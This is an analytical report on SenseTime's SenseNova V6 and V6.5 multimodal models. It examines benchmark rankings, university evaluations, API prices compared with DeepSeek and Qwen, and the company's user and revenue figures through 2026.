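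SuperCLUE's December 2025 ranking of multimodal models covered 20 kinds of task in basic cognition, visual reasoning and visual applications. V6.5 Pro scored 75.35, ahead of Doubao-seed-1.6-vision, ERNIE-5.0 and Qwen3. According to SenseTime, it led the Chinese models in seven of the 20, including text recognition, logical reasoning and scientific reasoning. It was also the only Chinese model to score above the leading models' average in visual reasoning.

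SenseTime (2026) announced the result on 12 January as "No.1 in China in 2025", although it came from a single month's ranking. The company compared V6.5 Pro with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but left out Gemini's overall score, so the announcement does not show how far V6.5 Pro was from the best foreign model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the next edition, in February 2026, with 84.87, according to Seekool's *Gemini 3.1-Pro-Preview Tops SuperCLUE-VLM Rankings* (2026). V6.5 Pro's December score was 9.5 points lower, but the two scores are comparable only if SuperCLUE kept the questions and scoring the same.

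SenseTime also claimed in the announcement that "SenseNova" had surpassed GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in spatial intelligence. This probably refers to the separate SenseNova-SI models, such as the one in SenseTime's *SenseNova SI 1.1 Qwen3 VL 8B*. V6.5 Pro itself scored 34.5 for spatial understanding on OpenCompass's private questions.

### Tests by university researchers

The most detailed outside test of V6 is *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, from the University of Hong Kong (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It tested 32 models on questions that required both the text and the picture. Some tested logic or everyday knowledge, some came from Chinese entrance exams and MMMU, and others covered social issues, for example by asking for the message of a cartoon. Twenty-nine master's and doctoral students marked the answers. For each question, they practised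 on three answers, then marked all the models' answers in random order.

HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (2025) gave SenseTime's reasoning model a score of 80, which tied it for eleventh place, one point behind Qwen 3. The ranking lists the model as "SenseChat V6 (Thinking)", but the Chinese version uses the SenseNova name. V6 Pro scored 75 and tied for twenty-second with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 in thinking mode came first with 91, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro in thinking mode was the best Chinese model with 85.

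The tie with Gemini agrees with the OpenCompass ranking, where V6 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost level. However, both V6 models scored below GPT-4o's 84. SenseTime claimed to have beaten GPT-4o on data tables, and this result suggests the advantage did not extend to reasoning about pictures.

Small differences in the Hong Kong ranking deserve little weight. Llama 3.3 70B scored 76, one point more than V6 Pro, although Meta released it as a text-only model. The researchers may have used an app that described the pictures to it, or some questions may have been easier to answer from the text than intended.

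Jiang and colleagues also tested 37 models on mathematical olympiad problems. Three people who had trained for Chinese or Hong Kong olympiad teams marked the solutions for correctness, logic and originality. V6 in thinking mode scored 27 out of 100, compared with 48 for GPT-5 in thinking mode and 44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best Chinese models scored 28, while DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao's thinking mode each scored 20. V6 Pro, the non-reasoning version, scored only 8.

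Other academic benchmarks did not include SenseTime's models. In November 2025, four months after V6.5 launched, *MME-CC* tested 16 other models on mazes, jigsaw puzzles, room layouts and similar tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 42.66, while people scored about 96 on a sample of the questions. Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision, which V6.5 Pro beat in SuperCLUE's ranking a month later, scored 40.08 in thinking mode.

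The most relevant missing result is a score on *RBench-V* (Guo, Chu and colleagues, 2025), because the main novelty of V6.5 was reasoning with images. *RBench-V* contains 803 problems that people usually solve by drawing, such as adding a line to a geometric figure or tracing a path through a maze. It was published in May 2025, before V6.5 existed, and did not test V6. OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the models tested, with 25.8%, while human experts scored 82.3%. *RBench-V* also found that models often turned geometry problems into algebra and solved them in text, so a high score in geometry is weak evidence that a model reasons with images. If V6.5's drawings help it as SenseTime claims, it should do unusually well on *RBench-V*, particularly on the mazes and counting tasks, where algebra is little use.

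### Safety

SenseTime reported no safety tests in the launch announcement for either model, and the rankings it advertised mostly measure ability. HallusionBench tests whether a model describes things that are not in the picture, and SuperCLUE includes content moderation among its visual applications. Neither shows how a model responds to someone seeking help with a crime. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告*, studied this more directly in 28 multimodal models. In one question, the user shows a photograph of what appears to be an opium poppy and asks how to grow it, and a good answer warns that doing so is illegal in mainland China. Doubao Seed 1.6 scored 6.29 for safety and responsibility, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 models scored between 6.15 and 6.22. Their discussion of the results does not mention SenseNova. The researchers found that strong performance did not guarantee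 safety, so V6.5's high rankings cannot replace a safety test.

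## What do they cost, and how did they fare against DeepSeek, Qwen and other rivals?

V6 Pro cost less than a tenth as much as SenseTime's previous flagship language model, but more than some text models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. V6 Reasoner cost about the same as DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. SenseTime's generative AI revenue grew 73% in the first half of 2025, but V6 was on sale for less than twelve weeks of that period.

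### What V6 cost per request

*Tokens Postpaid*, the price list for SenseTime's SenseCore cloud service, covers only the models before V6. SenseChat-5, the language model of the SenseNova 5 generation, costs RMB 40 per million input tokens and RMB 100 per million output tokens.

The V6 prices come from 302.AI, a reseller that lists each developer's official price next to its own, which is 10% higher. It lists V6 Pro at an official price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.30 per million output tokens (*SenseNova-V6-Pro*, 2025). At official prices, V6 Reasoner costs $0.60 and $2.30 (*SenseNova-V6-Reasoner*, 2025), and V6 Turbo costs $0.25 and $0.65 (*SenseNova-V6-Turbo*, 2025).

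Without the markup, the reseller 302.AI's prices for an older model match SenseTime's own after rounding. *SenseChat-Turbo* (2024) lists 302.AI's prices as $0.33 and $0.77, or $0.30 and $0.70 without the markup. SenseTime's list prices are RMB 2 and RMB 5, or about $0.28 and $0.69. 302.AI's descriptions are less reliable than its prices. It describes V6 Turbo as costing a quarter to a third as much as V6 Pro, but the prices it lists for V6 Turbo are exactly half those for V6 Pro.

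The table shows the cost of 1,000 requests, each with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, at RMB 7.2 to the dollar. The DeepSeek prices are what CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, charged in April 2025. The Qwen-Plus prices are for the April 2025 version, but they come from a 2026 copy of Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* and may have been different at launch.

| Model | Accepts images? | Input, RMB per million tokens | Output, RMB per million tokens | 1,000 requests, RMB |
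|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseChat-5 | No | 40 | 100 | 600 |
| V6 Reasoner | Yes | 4.3 | 16.6 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 4 | 16 | 72 |
| V6 Pro | Yes | 3.6 | 9.4 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 2 | 8 | 36 |
| V6 Turbo | Yes | 1.8 | 4.7 | 27 |
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning on | No | 0.8 | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning off | No | 0.8 | 2 | 12 |

V6 Reasoner's price is so close to R1's that SenseTime may have copied it. The reseller's dollar figures look rounded, and RMB 4 and RMB 16 would convert to roughly $0.60 and $2.30. For that price, V6 Reasoner could read photographs and scanned forms, while R1 took only text. A customer with scanned documents would have needed a second model to convert them to text for R1, and would have lost any layout information the text didn't capture.

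Reasoning models usually write far more than 2,000 tokens. Alibaba bills the chain of thought as output, and if SenseTime does the same, a request that produces 20,000 tokens costs RMB 0.37 on V6 Reasoner and RMB 0.36 on R1, about seven times the cost of a short answer from V6 Pro. SenseTime advertised chains of up to 64,000 tokens, but the reseller gives all three V6 models a context of 32,000 tokens, the most they can handle at once, so the longest chains may not have been available through it.

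The price per token is also an imperfect guide to cost because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, as CTyun warns its customers. The differences can be much larger for video. V6 compresses ten minutes of video into 16,000 tokens, which would cost less than one US cent at V6 Pro's input price. A rival that charged half as much per token but needed 64,000 tokens for the same video would cost twice as much.

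### Was V6 the cheapest in the industry?

SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2025* describes V6's inference costs as "the lowest in the industry". China Daily and Cao reported much the same claim at the launch. SenseTime did not say which models it compared V6 with, or publish a cost per token.

The claim is wrong if it refers to prices and "the industry" includes text models, because DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus were both cheaper than V6 Pro. Even V6 Turbo cost more than Qwen-Plus. The claim could still be true of multimodal models alone. The fairest test would be to compare SenseTime's prices with those of Alibaba's vision models in spring 2025, rather than with Qwen-Plus's.

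At the V6 launch event, SenseTime's cloud division made the more modest claim that it had brought the cost of running multimodal models down to that of language models, according to the Chinese technology news site ijiwei. The similar prices of V6 Reasoner and R1 are consistent with that claim.

SenseTime may also charge less to win customers, so its prices are not a reliable measure of its costs. An earlier promotion gave new business customers 50 million free tokens, according to Sina Technology's *Sensetime announced the release of a large model 0 yuan purchase plan*. Those tokens would have been worth RMB 2,000 at SenseChat-5's input price, and would be worth $25 at V6 Pro's.

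SenseTime's other efficiency figures are hard to use because they don't have a consistent baseline. In April 2025, ijiwei reported that SenseTime's cloud ran models for online users 15% faster than leading competitors. In its August results, SenseTime described the same 15% as an improvement over the previous version of its own cloud software. Both claims could be true, but one may be a mistake.

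### V6.5's threefold improvement

At the V6.5 launch, SenseTime said the model's ratio of performance to cost was over three times that of V6. The company also reported that throughput, the amount of data the hardware processes in a given time, was over 20% higher in pretraining and over 35% higher in inference, and that reinforcement learning was 40% more efficient.

Only the inference gain directly affects the cost of answering a customer. If the same hardware produces 1.35 times as many tokens for the same money, each token costs about 26% less (1/1.35 ≈ 0.74). For a threefold improvement in performance relative to cost, performance would also have to rise by a factor of about 2.2 (3/1.35).

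The public benchmarks do not show anything like that. V6.5 Pro's average on OpenCompass's ranking was only about 2% higher than V6 Pro's. Multiplying the three efficiency gains gives 1.2 × 1.4 × 1.35 ≈ 2.3, still short of three. Combining them this way would also be strange, because a company trains a model once but runs it for every request.

Something else must account for the rest. V6.5 might need fewer tokens per task, but it would have to use about 55% fewer to close the gap, and adding images to its chains of thought probably increases its token use. SenseTime might have compared a small version of V6.5 with a larger version of V6 that performed equally well. It might also have measured performance on tasks where V6 was especially weak. Any of these comparisons could be reasonable, but each would mean something different to a buyer.

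Neither SenseCore's price list nor the reseller's V6 pages include V6.5, so it is unclear whether customers received any of the threefold saving. If SenseTime had passed it on in full, V6.5 Pro would have cost about $0.17 per million input tokens and $0.43 per million output tokens.

### Selling a closed model against open ones

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team released models with open weights, while SenseTime kept V6 closed, so V6 customers depended on SenseTime for access and pricing. Any cloud company can run an open model and compete to offer it cheaply, as China Telecom did with R1. A bank can also install one on its own machines and keep its documents in-house.

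At the V6 launch event, SenseTime also promoted a cloud service on which customers could select, adapt and deploy DeepSeek. Yang Fan, the co-founder who runs the cloud division, said SenseTime wanted to "actively embrace the open-source ecosystem", according to an ijiwei article that also described open models as close to closed ones in ability. SenseTime could therefore sell computing to customers who preferred DeepSeek to V6, but the service also made it easy for V6's potential customers to choose a rival.

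Xu Li explained his commercial reasoning most clearly in August 2026, when he said that SenseTime's combination of models, computing and agents would let it "move beyond pure price competition" (SenseTime, 2026). He wanted to lower the cost of tokens and charge for agents that complete whole tasks inside a customer's business. This is a sensible response to free models, because a working claims-processing system is harder to replace than a model. It does not explain why V6 had to be closed, since a company can also sell such systems on top of an open model.

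By then SenseTime had started releasing open models of its own, beginning with U1 in April. In October it released Loop-9B-Preview under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use and modify the model commercially. TechNode reported that SenseTime also published instructions for running and training it. The final version, released in November, handles up to 512,000 tokens at once, according to Yicai's *商汤科技发布SenseNova Loop-9B* (2026).

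TechNode reported that SenseTime offers 6.8 Flash, its newer model for office agents, through Raccoon and a paid token plan. Its approach in late 2026 thus resembles that of many software companies, which give developers free tools and charge businesses for finished products.

### Prices in 2026

DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April 2026 at $3.48 per million output tokens and the smaller V4-Flash at $0.28. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) compares these prices with $30 for OpenAI and $25 for Anthropic, and notes that other Chinese developers had been raising theirs. Because V4-Pro is open, other hosts set their own rates. Doubleword charges $3.96 for the August version, or $1.98 for customers who can wait up to a day (*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*).

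In September 2026, Alibaba's flagship qwen3.8-max cost RMB 12 per million input tokens and RMB 36 per million output tokens. The equivalent prices were RMB 2 and RMB 8 for qwen3.7-plus, before a temporary discount, and RMB 0.8 and RMB 2.7 for qwen3.8-flash. The 1,000 requests in the earlier example would cost RMB 192 with qwen3.8-max, RMB 36 with qwen3.7-plus and RMB 13 with qwen3.8-flash. That is a fourteenfold difference within one company's catalogue, so a claim to have the lowest cost means little without a stated level of ability.

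By then Qwen was also well ahead of V6.5 Pro on OpenCompass's private questions.

### Press and investors

The press treated V6 mainly as a business strategy. Cao's article in the *South China Morning Post* presented it as SenseTime's attempt to stand out in a crowded market, and attributed the performance and cost claims to the company. *China Daily* followed the announcement more closely, and neither newspaper tested the model.

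SenseTime's share price showed little lasting reaction to V6. In late August 2025, TMTPost's *SenseTime Reports Strong H1 2025 Results* reported that the shares had risen 48.2% since the start of the year and roughly 40% since early July. These figures imply a rise of only about 6% from January to early July, a period that includes the V6 launch, but they don't rule out a brief jump or fall in April.

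V6.5 launched during the much stronger period that followed, but there was other good news too. TMTPost linked a one-day rise of 8.9% to a Chinese government plan to spread the use of AI through the economy, and described SenseTime's half-year results as better than the market had expected. There is therefore no good way to tell how much V6.5 contributed.

The gains did not last. SenseTime's market value fell by a quarter, from HK$80.8 billion at the time of TMTPost's August 2025 article to HK$60.4 billion a year later.

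### Customers, and the number of Raccoon users

In its half-year announcement, SenseTime names China Merchants Bank, the Bank of Ningbo and the insurer China Pacific among the users of Raccoon's finance edition. It also describes work with Xiaomi on smart glasses and with Galbot and Fourier on robots that use V6.5. The list is respectable, but it does not show how much each customer spent or whether it includes small trials as well as company-wide purchases.

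SenseTime reported over 10 million Raccoon users when it announced V6.5 in July 2025, but only over 3 million in its half-year results a month later. The results also list over 10 million users for Kapi Camera and Kapi Accounting, two separate consumer apps. In July, SenseTime probably either attached the Kapi figure to Raccoon or counted both product lines together.

Three million is the better figure for Raccoon's users. It is more recent and comes from a stock-exchange filing that separates the two groups of apps. Many of these users were probably inactive, however. Raccoon processed 10 billion tokens a day, or about 3,300 per user, which is less than the 12,000 used by a single request in the earlier example.

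### Revenue from models and from computing

SenseTime's generative AI revenue reached RMB 1,815.5 million in the first half of 2025, 77% of the company's total. This category includes the cloud service, the SenseNova models and applications such as Raccoon, and the half-year results do not separate model sales from computing sales. Some of the cloud customers, including HiDream.ai and Shengshu Technology, build their own video-generation models, so their spending is weak evidence of demand for V6.

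At V6 Pro's prices, Raccoon's 10 billion tokens a day would bring in roughly RMB 7 million to RMB 17 million over six months, depending on the mix of input and output, which is less than 1% of SenseTime's generative AI revenue. Raccoon customers may pay for subscriptions or private installations instead, and other customers use SenseNova directly. But selling tokens at these prices produces little revenue without very high volume.

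Computing also appears to be a large part of SenseTime's costs. Hardware and subcontracting made up 85.7% of its cost of sales, and the company blamed hardware and data-centre costs for a fall in gross margin from 44.1% to 38.5%. These figures cover the whole company, including its older computer-vision business, so they don't provide an exact breakdown of the models' costs.

SenseTime lost RMB 1.49 billion in that half-year, compared with RMB 2.48 billion a year earlier. Much of the improvement came from a gain of RMB 938 million from selling subsidiaries, without which the loss would have been about RMB 2.43 billion before any tax effect. SenseTime's "adjusted" loss, which it said had halved, also included this gain. Research and development cost RMB 2.12 billion, more than the generative AI business took in.

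In the first half of 2026, SenseTime made its first net profit since going public, RMB 617 million. Generative AI revenue grew by 28.2% to RMB 2.33 billion, much more slowly than the year before. DoNews' *商汤上市以来首度盈利* (2026) attributes the profit partly to better operations and partly to gains in the value of SenseTime's stakes in other AI companies. TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？* similarly credits smaller losses in the main business and gains on investments. On SenseTime's adjusted measure, which leaves out changes in the value of investments, it still lost RMB 386 million.

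SenseTime also had trouble collecting what customers owed. Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏* (2026) reported that receivables had risen by almost a fifth in six months and that 46.3% of them, RMB 3.26 billion, were over three years old. That share was down from 61% in June 2025. SenseTime traces many of the old debts to its "smart city" projects for public-sector customers, which predate V6.

Growth then picked up again. SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of RMB 3.79 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which implies about RMB 880 million in the third quarter, roughly 60% more than a year earlier. Generative AI revenue more than doubled in that quarter. The cloud service handled 6 trillion tokens a day in October, up from 2.4 trillion in July, but SenseTime did not say how many came from its own models.
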